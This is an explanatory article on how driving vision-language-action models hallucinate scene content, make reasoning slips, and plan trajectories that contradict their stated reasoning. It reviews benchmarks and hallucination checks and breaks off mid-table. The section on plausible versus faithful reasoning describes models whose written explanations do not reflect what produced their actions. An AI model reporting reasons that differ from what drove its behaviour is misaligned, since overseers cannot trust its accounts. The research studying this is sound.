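# Scene hallucination and reasoning-to-action errors in driving vision-language models

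## How driving models turn camera images into words and a planned path

A driving vision-language-action model (driving VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and other signals from a car and produces a short text about the road and the maneuver to make, along with a path for the car over the next few seconds. Developers build such models by starting with a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and produces text, and adding a part that turns the network's internal results into the path.

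Earlier self-driving software mostly used separate modules to detect objects, predict their movement and plan. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes how perception errors grew as they passed from one module to the next, and how hand-written rules failed in unusual scenes. Researchers then trained single networks that go straight from images to a path. These networks did not explain their choices and were still fragile in the long tail, the many driving situations that are each rare. Researchers added language to address both weaknesses. A model with broad knowledge from text might handle a situation missing from its driving data, and engineers or regulators can check the reasons it writes.

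The written reason is useful only if it describes the road accurately, its logic holds and the planned path matches it. Driving models can fail any of these conditions separately, and each kind of failure needs different tests and fixes.

### What goes in and what comes out

In a hypothetical scene, a car travels at 50 km/h in the right lane of a street with two lanes in its direction. Sixty meters ahead, a row of cones closes the right lane. The left lane is free and there are no pedestrians. A competent driver slows down and steers left.

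Camera frames make up most of the model's input. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which appear throughout the research on this subject, by default take four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, according to *LLM Info*, NVIDIA's reference page on the family. The network cuts each frame into patches and converts them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first of these models, a frame of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.

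The second input is ego history, the car's recent positions and speeds. It is small but informative because a car moving straight at a steady speed usually continues to do so. Many models also take a route instruction, such as "turn left in 200m", an example from NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026). Without one, the network's inputs don't indicate which way the route goes at an intersection.

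The first output is the reasoning trace, the text about the scene and the intended maneuver. A good trace for the invented scene would be "Slow down and move left because cones close the right lane ahead." The form of the trace varies by model. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a single sentence of cause and effect for the Alpamayo models, a structured chain of steps for AutoVLA, and several rounds of questions and answers for ORION.

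The second output is the trajectory, the planned path as a series of future positions. In the released Alpamayo models, it has 64 points at intervals of 0.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would cover about 89 meters in those 6.4 seconds and reach the cones after 4.3 seconds, so the closure lies well within the plan. For each step, the network produces an acceleration and a curvature (how tightly the path bends), and a simple motion model uses them to calculate the positions. The new speed is the old speed plus acceleration times 0.1 seconds, and the heading turns by roughly the curvature times the distance covered. NVIDIA's researchers chose this form because sensor noise disturbed training on raw positions. It yields paths that a car can physically follow, but these can include a straight line into the cones.

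### Three errors in one scene

A scene hallucination is a false statement that an object, signal or lane layout is present or in a particular state. In the example scene, the trace might read, "A pedestrian is stepping out from behind the cones, so stop," when there is no pedestrian. The logic is sound, since stopping would be right if somebody were there. Reporting a green light as red is also a scene hallucination. Failing to mention the cones is an omission. Some studies count omissions as hallucinations, which raises their reported rates.

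A reasoning slip is a step that contradicts the scene or earlier steps, or does not follow from them. Suppose the trace reads: "Cones stand in the right lane, so the left lane is closed; keep right." The cones are real and their lane is correct, but the conclusion is wrong.

In a reasoning-to-action error, the model states the right maneuver but plans a different, worse trajectory. For example, it writes "The right lane is closed ahead; slow and steer left", but its planned trajectory continues straight at 50 km/h. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) open *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* with almost exactly this case, and point out that existing benchmarks would miss the contradiction because they grade only the path or only the text.

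Coherence is the general term for agreement between the stated maneuver and the trajectory, whatever the cause. An output can lack coherence without meeting both parts of the definition of a reasoning-to-action error. Suppose the phantom pedestrian leads the model to write "stop", but the trajectory slows and passes the cones on the left. The trajectory is then better than the stated maneuver. An output can also be coherent and dangerous, as when a model invents a pedestrian and plans a full stop in a moving lane, endangering the traffic behind it.

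### Why training leaves room for these errors

Let x stand for the whole input (camera frames, ego history and any text), c for the reasoning and a for the trajectory. A model that writes first and plans second splits the probability of its output into two factors:

p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) · p(a | c, x)

The first factor, p(c | x), is the probability of the text c given the input x. The second, p(a | c, x), is the probability of the path a given the text and the input. Supervised training uses recorded drives paired with reasoning written by people or other models. It adjusts the network to give those texts and paths a higher probability by minimizing the average of −log p(c | x) − log p(a | c, x).

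Neither term measures whether the text matches the road or the path. The first only pushes the network toward sentences like those in the training data, and a phrase such as "yield to the pedestrian" may be likely near a crosswalk whether or not anyone is crossing. The second allows a to depend on c but does not require it, because a can also depend on x. In the invented scene, the cones are visible in the images, so a network can learn to steer left from the pixels alone and score just as well as if it had used the sentence.

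The lowest loss that any network can reach on the second term is the conditional entropy H(a | c, x). For a network that ignores the text, it is H(a | x). The incentive to use the text is the difference between them, the mutual information I(a; c | x), which measures how much the text reveals about the path beyond what the input reveals. When the input nearly determines the path, as on an empty straight road, this difference is close to zero, so linking words to motion can barely lower the loss.

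NVIDIA's training data do contain some incentive to use the trace. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, human and automatic labelers took the causes in each trace from the two seconds of video before a decision, but used the six seconds afterwards to determine which maneuver the driver chose. Training traces therefore contain information about the future, such as whether the driver went or waited at a gap in traffic. On the road, the model derives its trace from x alone, with some randomness in the choice of words, so the trace cannot add new evidence about the scene. It can still help by committing the model to one of several reasonable maneuvers or by spelling out an intermediate step. But the path decoder learned from correct traces and must work there with traces that may be wrong.

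The paper lists limits of supervised training, including explanations that cite causes not in the scene and explanations that contradict the planned path. In response, NVIDIA added a training stage that rewards agreement between the explanation and the path. Experiments on released models support the concern about mismatches, because they show that the path often changes little when the text changes.

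### Four routes from the text to the path

How far the trajectory can depend on the text is also a matter of how the parts connect.

AutoVLA connects its reasoning to its planned path most directly. It writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with action tokens, each of which stands for a short physical movement from a fixed codebook. Every new token depends on the tokens before it, so editing the reasoning directly changes the context from which the model generates the path. But that context also includes the image tokens, and training determines how much weight each part receives. Wagner and colleagues suggest that AutoVLA's action tokens may depend only to a limited extent on its reasoning tokens.

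The Alpamayo models hand the job to a separate action decoder, the part of a model that produces the trajectory. While the language model processes its input and writes the trace, it stores intermediate results for every token, in what engineers know as the key-value cache. The decoder takes the stored states for the images, the ego motion and the reasoning all at once. It works by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind image generators. During training, researchers blend the true sequence of accelerations and curvatures, a, with random noise ε in a proportion t:

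aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

The decoder learns to predict the direction a − ε, from the noise ε to the real path a. To generate a path, it starts from pure noise and takes ten steps along the directions it predicts. Different noise can give a different path, so the same sentence may accompany several paths. The method is fast, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 milliseconds from input to output in a test car.

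NVIDIA also trains the language model in this design to write the path itself, as 128 tokens that follow the reasoning, but the car never uses that version. NVIDIA trains the decoder separately and blocks its training signal from flowing back into the language model, so errors in the final path do not change the stored states that carry the text.

ORION has a much narrower link between its language and its planned path. It answers questions in three rounds, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. It then compresses the result into a planning token, a single list of numbers from which another network generates the path (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *VLADriveBench*). The planner never receives the sentences themselves, only what the compression keeps, which may not include their meaning.

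The model OneVL first produces hidden reasoning tokens that people cannot read. It plans the path from these tokens, and an auxiliary decoder turns them into a readable explanation. Wagner and colleagues note that corrupting this explanation cannot change the path, because the path does not depend on it. The explanation may still be accurate, since it comes from the same hidden tokens as the path.

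### The Alpamayo models and the question of reinforcement learning

NVIDIA published the R1 paper in late 2025 and announced the open model in January 2026 under a new name, Alpamayo 1, though researchers have largely kept the old name. The released model has 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about 8 billion in the language model and 2 billion in the decoder. Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026 at the same size, with a newer language model and support for route instructions in words. Alpamayo 2 Super, which Wagner and colleagues list as Alpamayo 2, has 34 billion parameters and takes views from all around the car. It was released on August 4, 2026, according to *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), the NVIDIA page that accompanies the weights.

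NVIDIA describes all of these as teacher models that run in data centers. Developers are meant to distill them into smaller models that run in the car, so an error rate measured on an Alpamayo model is not the error rate of any vehicle on sale.

The downloadable R1 model may not have gone through the reinforcement learning that the R1 paper describes as the last stage of training. In that stage, the model produces its own traces and paths and is rewarded for sound reasoning, agreement between text and path, and the quality of the path. Manalu and colleagues, who tested the downloadable model, state that it had supervised training only. Nguyen and colleagues mention reinforcement learning for version 1.5 but not for R1. NVIDIA's table of the family likewise lists this training for 1.5 but not for Alpamayo 1, although the same page presents the paper and the released model as one artifact.

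The released Alpamayo R1 model was probably trained with supervised learning only. The paper's experiments also used other versions of the model, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 700,000 annotated video segments, whereas NVIDIA reports 3 million reasoning traces for the released version. Below, "Alpamayo R1" therefore refers to the released weights, and results from the reinforcement-learning experiments are attributed to the paper by name.

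NVIDIA's March announcement confirmed that Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, and its *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* confirms the same for Alpamayo 2 Super. Comparing R1 with 1.5 can at most suggest what reinforcement learning contributed, because NVIDIA lists different language models for the two, and Nguyen and colleagues add that 1.5 had more training data. Manalu and colleagues, however, present reinforcement learning as the only difference between them.

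### Plausible reasoning and faithful reasoning

Even a trace that is true, logical and coherent with the path may fail to explain it. Suppose that in the invented scene a van ahead has already moved into the left lane. The model writes that it will steer left because of the cones, and the path goes left. If the network was following the van, the path would have gone left even without the cones. The trace is then plausible, because it convinces a human reader, but not faithful, because it does not reflect what produced the trajectory.

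The distinction comes from research on text-only models, where Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a biasing cue in the prompt could shift answers by up to 36% while the written reasoning never mentioned it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and checked whether the answer changed.

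Because a driving model outputs a path rather than a single answer, researchers have to adapt such tests to measure how far the path moves. They also need an intervention of some kind, because a high coherence score cannot establish faithfulness. The text and path may agree only because both come from the same images.

### Measuring a path, and the roads behind the numbers

The usual yardstick is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in meters between matching points of two trajectories. For trajectories with H points, w₁ to w_H and w′₁ to w′_H, it is

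ADE = (1/H) · Σ ‖wᵢ − w′ᵢ‖

Most studies measure average displacement error (ADE) between the model's path and the one a human driver took. Manalu and colleagues measure it between two paths from the same model, before and after a change to its input, so a large ADE means that the change moved the path a lot, not necessarily that the plan was bad. A common variant, minADE, is the lowest ADE among several sampled paths, usually six.

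ADE weights every meter of error equally, so it is a poor guide to danger. Suppose the human driver in the invented scene moves 3.5 meters to the left. A path that matches the driver's forward progress but stays in the closed lane is at most 3.5 meters off at any point, so its ADE is below 3.5 meters. A path that changes lanes correctly but runs 5 km/h faster than the driver gets steadily farther ahead and averages about 4.5 meters of error over 6.4 seconds, so it scores worse than the path through the cones.

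In the R1 paper, the smallest model without reasoning had a best-of-six error of 0.971 meters at six seconds. A route instruction reduced the error to 0.834 meters, and adding reasoning text reduced it further to 0.794. On a set of difficult scenes, the text reduced the error more, from 0.994 to 0.868 meters. This pattern fits the mutual information argument that text adds little when the input already determines the path. It does not prove that the decoder uses the text, because training the model to write reasons could improve its internal representation of the scene even if the decoder ignores them.

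All of these figures come from open-loop tests, which score one plan against a fixed recording that the plan cannot change. In a closed-loop test, the car moves, the cameras deliver new views, and the model plans again. A straight path toward the cones might then be harmless if a later plan swerves in time, but small errors might also build up until the car leaves the road. NVIDIA's simulator for such tests, AlpaSim, reconstructs real streets from recordings and renders new camera views as the car departs from the original route. In the R1 paper's tests, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake in response to the car's mistakes.

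Four names recur in the evidence:

- nuScenes is a public collection of real drives with camera footage and labels. By Wagner and colleagues' count, driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of its maneuvers.
- NAVSIM is a benchmark on real recordings that rolls each plan forward for a few seconds in a simplified simulation, with no reaction from other traffic, and checks for collisions and progress.
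- PhysicalAI-AV is NVIDIA's public dataset. NVIDIA puts it at 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries, in clips of 20 seconds.
- CARLA is a driving simulator with computer-generated streets, where researchers can place a pedestrian or a stopped car exactly where they want one.

CARLA's images look quite unlike real footage. Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION and the Alpamayo models in CARLA, but only ORION had been trained on CARLA data. The Alpamayo models had been trained on data from real roads, so some of their errors in CARLA may come from the unfamiliar graphics.

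## Tests that ask models what is in a traffic scene

The most direct test for scene hallucination is to show a model a road image, ask what is in it and compare the answer with human labels. This requires no car or simulator, so researchers can score thousands of answers cheaply. Most of these tests used general-purpose VLMs from 2023 and 2024, and the error rates they reported no longer describe the best models. They still show how a model can answer correctly without relying on the image.

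### Right answers from a black image

Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 models on DriveBench, a benchmark of 19,200 images and 20,498 questions based on nuScenes drives (*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, ICCV 2025). The models saw scenes in 17 conditions: the clean image, 15 kinds of image corruption (such as fog, motion blur and lost camera frames), and a black image that left only the text of the question. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o, versions of LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, and two models trained for driving, DriveLM and Dolphins.

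One set of multiple-choice questions gives the position of a vehicle in the image and asks whether it is going ahead, turning left or turning right. People answered 93.3% of a sample correctly from clean images. GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the image and 59.5% with a black image in its place. Four of the seven models compared changed by no more than 2.5 points when the image was blacked out. The other three lost between 20 and 37 points, which is a better result because a model that uses the image should do worse without it. Phi-3 fell to 17.5%, about half the score expected from random guessing among three options, so it may have declined to answer many questions. The larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% in both conditions. Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 chose "Going Ahead" whatever the image showed.

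Damaged images lowered human accuracy considerably, while most models barely changed. The black-image results suggest that this was because many of the models did not rely much on the image, rather than because they were robust to damage. Some could recognize the damage when a question mentioned it. LLaVA-NeXT then lost about 20 points of accuracy on average, and some models replied that they could not tell from the image how the object was moving, although they answered as if the image were clear when the question did not mention the damage.

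### How language priors fill in the road

A language prior is a model's expectation of an answer from the wording alone, before it takes the image into account. Let y be the answer, q the question and v the image. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model should give each answer is

p(y | q, v) ∝ p(y | q) · p(v | y, q)

The factor p(y | q) is the prior, and p(v | y, q) measures how well the image fits the answer. In the question set behind DriveBench, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own next movement were "Going Ahead". If a model has learned this proportion, the image must favor the other answers by about 3.7 to 1 (78.6 divided by 21.4) before they are together as likely as "Going Ahead". Fog moves the image evidence toward 1 to 1, and a black image leaves only the prior, but the answer can be worded just as confidently in either case.

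Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for this reason, but the wording of a question can still contain clues. For example, a question may name the front camera and a point near the middle of its image, where most vehicles are probably traveling in the same direction as the car. Qwen2-VL's answers varied with these positions even when it was given no image.

Language priors can also add objects to a scene. In *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to list the important objects in the views of six cameras. For one of the rear cameras, the model described construction with cranes and barriers that were not there. The researchers suspect that the model had seen construction in the front view and carried it over without checking the rear view. Roadworks often stretch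 along a street, so the description sounds plausible. In another scene, the model mistook an advertising board at a bus stop for a street sign. These two examples don't show how often such errors occur.

Yu and colleagues also found that marking the road's vanishing point on the image raised the overall score of the 7-billion-parameter version from 40.6 to 45.8, but lowered that of the 32-billion-parameter version from 52.8 to 51.1. They suggest that the larger language component may have stronger priors, which outweighed the visual evidence, though they also mention a possible mistake in their settings.

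False text in a prompt can also override what the image shows. *AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) put an untrue statement before each question, such as a wrong number of green lights. On questions about Japanese road scenes, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 40.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 53.0% to 7.3% for the driving model DriveLM-Agent.

AutoTrust was an early attempt at a broad test, with more than 10,000 scenes and 18,000 questions from eight datasets. It compared two general models with four trained for driving. On closed questions, where the model picks from fixed answers, GPT-4o-mini got 56.1% right and LLaVA-v1.6 got 54.1%. The driving models ranged from 32.9% to 51.1%. Training on a narrow set of driving questions had evidently not made these models more accurate overall, although some were much smaller, and the weakest had only 738 million parameters.

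The open questions in AutoTrust show how hard it is to grade free text. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer, and on average gave GPT-4o-mini 98.2% of the reference's score. GPT-4o-mini got little more than half of the closed questions right, so it is unlikely to have described scenes almost perfectly, and the grader was probably rewarding fluent writing. DriveBench had a similar problem, with GPT-3.5 giving GPT-4o's planning answers 75.8 points when the image was clean and 73.2 when it was black. Yu and colleagues also noticed that longer answers tended to get higher marks.

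### Invented objects and missed objects

Having people check each statement avoids much of this problem. For *BetterCheck* (2025), Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues chose 500 front-camera images from 20 driving scenarios in the Waymo Open Dataset. They asked GPT-4o, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V, all old models by now, to describe each image three times in short sentences such as "There are cars." Reviewers judged 99.6% of GPT-4o's sentences correct, compared with 94.8% of MiniCPM-V's and 85.6% of LLaVA's. LLaVA often invented fire hydrants and parking meters. At least one false sentence appeared in 28% of LLaVA's descriptions and 3% of GPT-4o's.

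Omissions were far more common. GPT-4o failed to mention 22% of the traffic agents in Waymo's labels, LLaVA 44% and MiniCPM-V 74%. The researchers had discarded sentences longer than 50 characters, and MiniCPM-V tends to write long ones, so it may have mentioned some of the missing agents in the discarded text. The reviewers agreed with one another only 50% to 80% of the time, partly because they differed over wording. Some might not accept "car" for a pickup truck, for example.

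In September 2026, some of the same researchers published a stricter test, again with old models. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and LLaVA to list the relevant objects in 1,000 daytime nuScenes images from Boston. The models had to list vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians on the road, and traffic lights with their color, repeating each object as often as it appeared. They had to leave out anyone on a sidewalk. Two people labeled the images by the same rules and checked each other's work.

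The researchers distinguish three errors: an invented object, a missed object and a wrong count. All of them enter a single ratio. With G as the true list and L as the model's list, both with repeats, it is

error ratio = (|L \ G| + |G \ L|) / |G ∪ L|

Here |L \ G| is the number of surplus entries in the model's list, |G \ L| is the number of missing entries, and |G ∪ L| is the length of the shortest list that contains both. Suppose an image shows three cars, a pedestrian and a red light, and the model lists two cars, a bicycle and a red light. The bicycle is surplus, and one car and the pedestrian are missing, which makes three errors. The combined list has six entries (three cars, a pedestrian, a red light and a bicycle), so the ratio is 3/6, or 50%. Reporting the red light as green would add two errors, a surplus green light and a missing red one.

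| Model | Lists with no error | Average error ratio | Invented objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 73.3% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 50.8% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 41.0% | 252 | 1,591 |

The study calls both missed and invented objects hallucinations. GPT-4o missed almost 14 objects for each one it invented, so invented objects made up about 7% of its errors, compared with a third of LLaVA's. GPT-4.5-preview missed fewer objects than GPT-4o but invented more, perhaps because it was more likely to report objects it could barely detect.

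GPT-4o did much worse here than in BetterCheck, where 97% of its descriptions contained no false statement. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between the tasks, since "there are cars" is true whether the model has detected one car or nine, but a correct list must include all nine. The ratio is a crude measure of safety because missing the ninth car in a distant queue counts as much as missing a pedestrian straight ahead.

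### Lights, signs and lanes

To read a traffic light, a model must recognize it and work out which lane it controls. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light in a lane for straight traffic while the left-turn arrow is green. A model can identify both signals and still write that its own light is green. That statement would be a scene hallucination even though the model listed the objects correctly, and the car would run the red light if it acted on it.

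*Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, also ICCV 2025) tests these skills separately. Its benchmark, VLADBench, has 12,000 closed questions about some 2,000 static scenes and 3,000 dynamic ones, drawn from 12 public datasets. Most questions offer 4 to 10 possible answers. The scores combine accuracy with other measures, including whether the answer follows the required format, so a score of 50 does not mean that half the answers were right. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025.

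GPT-4o scored 69.1 on recognizing lights, signs and road markings, and 65.7 on lane relations, such as whether the car may change lanes. On signal relations, which include matching lights and signs to lanes, it scored 49.6, and no other model did better. Recognition and relation questions are weighted differently, so 69.1 and 49.6 are only roughly comparable. Both kinds of relation question give accuracy the same weight, so the 16-point gap between them is more informative. Some questions described the relevant signals and lanes. These hints improved the scores, but Li and colleagues conclude that the models' spatial reasoning was still limited.

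Training on driving data improved some of these skills and worsened others. A version of DriveLM had the highest traffic-light score of any model, 75.1, but scored only 21.2 on lane relations, where the general model it was built from had scored 45.7. An overall score would hide this trade-off, as does the error ratio in the qualification study, which counts traffic lights together with cars and pedestrians.

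### Checking one text against another

A car on the road has no human labels to check its descriptions against, so some methods compare several descriptions of the same image. They assume that the descriptions will agree on what is in the image and differ on hallucinated details.

Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, generate ten captions for an image and pick the one closest to their consensus. A sentence encoder turns each caption into a row of numbers, so that captions with similar meanings get similar rows. Together, the rows form a matrix M. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks M down into patterns, ordered by strength. The method keeps as few patterns as it needs to preserve 95% of the sum of squares in M, and these form a simplified matrix R. The remainder is E = M − R.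 Each caption i gets a score equal to the length of its row in the remainder:

hᵢ = ‖Eᵢ‖

The method selects the caption with the lowest score. In an invented example, the encoder uses two numbers, one for cars and one for a pedestrian, and converts three captions to (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.3). The third caption mentions a pedestrian who is not there. A single pattern close to the direction (1, 0.1) preserves 98% of the sum of squares. The accurate captions have remainders of 0.10 and the false one has 0.20, so the method correctly ranks the false caption last.

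Long and colleagues tested the method on 300 nuScenes images with three small, old models. They shrank the images and raised the randomness of the models' output to provoke more errors. Without any selection, 71% to 80% of the captions were free of hallucinations, depending on the model. Choosing among ten captions from the same model raised that share by 1 to 7 points, and choosing among captions from all three models raised it to 87%. They also tried a debate, in which each model revised its caption twice after being shown the other models' captions and the image again. Debate reached 79% to 82% and took at least twice as long.

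BetterCheck uses a simpler comparison, in which a checker model reads one sentence about an image and another description of the same image, then answers yes or no to whether the description supports the sentence. The checker does not look at the image. When Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had each model check its own sentences, GPT-4o accepted 91% of its correct sentences but also 59% of its false ones. LLaVA accepted 75% of its false sentences.

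In the 2026 qualification study, GPT-4o checked LLaVA's object lists in a similar way and was far too strict. It passed only 62 of 1,000 lists and rejected 633 that Mahawatta Dona and colleagues counted as correct. In their main result, however, only 7.8% of LLaVA's lists matched the labels. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the rate at which GPT-4o rejected correct lists is uncertain.

Agreement between texts is good evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three models wrongly reports a pedestrian at 10% of empty crosswalks. All three will make this mistake at 0.1% of the crosswalks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, but at up to 10% if the same scene features cause the errors. Models that learned from similar text are likely to share some language priors, and repeated captions from one model come from the same priors.

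In the miniature example, if two of the three captions include the phantom pedestrian, the accurate caption has the largest remainder and ranks last. If all three include the pedestrian, every remainder is zero. The yes-or-no checker fails in the same way, because each false description supports the others. Long and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor debate can correct an object that every model invents, even though debate lets the models look at the image again. Rare hazards create the reverse problem, because a caption that correctly mentions a mattress on the road becomes the outlier if it is the only one in ten to do so.

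### Newer models and their confidence

A model's confidence in its answer is another possible warning sign that requires no labels. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, October 2026) examined confidence in five models with at most 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, LLaVA-OneVision, the driving model DriveFusionQA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers compared clean images with versions that had glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens.

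On 1,000 questions based on French driving theory tests, the models answered between 45.5% (Alpamayo 1.5) and 55.8% correctly with clean images. No type of image damage lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points, a similar result to DriveBench's. Damage had a larger effect on 1,117 nuScenes questions about the presence, number and state of objects, where glare reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and Alpamayo 1.5's from 50.0% to 45.1%. These newer models therefore use the image for at least some questions, which qualifies the conclusion from DriveBench. They were much less accurate at estimating distance and heading. When an answer had to be within 25% of the true distance and 10 degrees of the true heading, Qwen3.5 had the highest accuracy on clean images, at 18.1%, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 9.5%.

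Confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. On clean nuScenes images, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 51.7% and Qwen3.5 scored 67.0%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Qwen3.5, the gap was 49.5 points on clean images and 63.4 points with glare, because glare made the model much less accurate without lowering its confidence by as much.

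Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that uses a model's internal attention to find and emphasize the relevant parts of an image. On clean images, it raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy by 7.4 points on the theory questions and by 8.0 on the nuScenes questions. The original images must therefore have contained useful evidence that the model had not fully used. On the test of distances and headings, however, the method lowered the model's score by 4.1 points. It also made the model's confidence less reliable on the theory questions, even though accuracy improved.

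### Why a wrong answer need not move the car

These tests used only Alpamayo 1.5's ability to answer questions, although it can also plan a path. Most of the other models have no action decoder. Even in a driving VLA, a wrong answer does not necessarily affect how the car drives. If Alpamayo 1.5 miscounts the parked cars on a street, its decoder can still plan a safe path because it also uses the images. The parking meters that LLaVA hallucinated would hardly matter even to a planner that treated them as real. A correct answer also does not rule out a reasoning-to-action error.

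A question such as "Is there a pedestrian?" also directs the model toward pedestrians, whereas on the road it has to select what to mention. Its error rate on such questions may therefore differ from the rate in the traces it writes while driving.

Li and colleagues trained a small model on different groups of driving questions and then had it plan paths on nuScenes. Its average position error was 0.65 meters after training on questions about recognizing objects and conditions, and 0.87 meters after training on questions about the behavior and intentions of other road users. Learning to recognize objects may help planning more, but the comparison cannot show whether any particular wrong answer would have changed a path. Long and colleagues leave for future work the closed-loop simulations that would trace how a false description affects planning and control.

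## Tests of the logic in driving explanations

To test a model's reasoning, researchers ask it which objects matter to the car, what would happen if one of them changed, and what the scene will look like a few seconds later. These questions are meant to catch errors such as "cones close the right lane, so keep right," which questions only about what is in the image would miss.

### Which objects affect the car

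*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible objects in a scene by their effect on the car. In the paper's example, the car approaches an intersection with a green light. A pedestrian stands by the crosswalk, and another car is parked on the right shoulder.

The green light is active, which means that the car would behave differently without it. Let S be the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. An object X is active if

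S(scene) ≠ S(scene without X)

where X is absent for the whole two seconds that the model observes. The pedestrian is dormant. They do not affect the car now, but they would if they stepped into the road, and an object counts as dormant only if a single realistic step of this kind could make it active within half a second. The parked car is a distractor because it is neither active nor dormant. The rules exclude surprises such as a door opening on a parked car, although a cautious driver would allow for them.

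To build the test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 camera images, overhead maps and motion data from nuScenes, and had it draw a graph of what influenced what in each scene. Human reviewers then checked all 3,189 graphs and corrected 46% of them. Most corrections changed an object's class, usually from cause to distractor. A strong general model thus misjudged causes in many ordinary scenes, though Chembu and colleagues note that their prompts may have contributed to the errors. When two people labeled 50 scenes independently, they agreed closely on active objects and distractors but less on dormant ones (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), since it is often debatable whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

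Language models then wrote questions from the corrected graphs, 7,285 in all, covering 815 moments of driving. The questions follow a hierarchy of causal reasoning by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with an added level for finding the causes in the first place. Applied to the intersection, they would run roughly as follows:

- **Discovery:** What is letting the car proceed?
- **Association:** Is the parked car the reason it is proceeding?
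- **Intervention:** Would the car have to brake if the pedestrian stepped off the curb?
- **Counterfactual:** The car did proceed. Would it have done so if the light had been red?

The last level is the hardest in principle, because the answer must account for both what actually happened and the imagined change. As a final check, an annotator answered 365 of the questions without seeing the official answers and disagreed with three.

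### Conditional reasoning and the pull of the question

Ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose VLMs each received images from four cameras at four moments, the car's recent motion, a route instruction and a question. About 83% of the questions were yes-or-no and the rest had four options, so random guessing would score 45.8%. The best model, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%. The best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%, but four driving models scored below chance.

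The models also had to explain their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o graded the explanations from 0 to 2 on four qualities. Every model scored lowest on conditionality, the recognition that one object's effect can depend on another. The average conditionality score was 0.54, compared with 0.98 for locating objects and 1.16 for agreement between explanation and answer. For example, if a car is waiting at a red light behind a stopped truck, a model might explain that the car could go if the light turned green. This explanation identifies a real cause but omits that the truck may still be in the way.

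A correct answer did not guarantee a good explanation. ORION answered 57.3% of the questions correctly, but its explanations scored an average of only 0.19 out of 2.

Some of the lowest scores were on yes/no questions that named a conspicuous distractor as the cause of the car's behavior. SimLingo got 14.3% of these right, UniDrive-VLA 15.4% and Alpamayo 1.5 16.7%. The correct answer is "no", and random guessing would be right half the time, so these models were not simply guessing. Chembu and colleagues conclude that training on driving data makes models attribute too much influence to eye-catching objects. But a model that tends to answer "yes" regardless of the question would score just as badly.

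On questions about two independent causes of the same behavior, the models that did best overall tended to do worst. Cosmos-Reason-2 got 28.9% right, while SimLingo, one of the weakest models, got 72.5%. Chembu and colleagues suggest that "no" is often the correct answer to these questions and that weak models habitually say no. This explanation doesn't fit well with SimLingo's failure on the distractor questions, where the same habit would have earned it a high score. ORION showed the reverse pattern, scoring 94.1% on the distractor questions and 12.1% on those about two causes. Both models probably favored one answer, but apparently not the one the explanation requires. Either way, the 72.5% is poor evidence that SimLingo can weigh two causes against each other.

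### Does training for driving weaken causal reasoning?

Comparing a driving VLA with the general model it was built on should show how the extra training changed it. Chembu and colleagues could match four driving models with a general model they had also tested.

| General model | Score | Driving model built on it | Score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | OpenREAD | 63.8% | −2.3 |
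| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | −11.2 |
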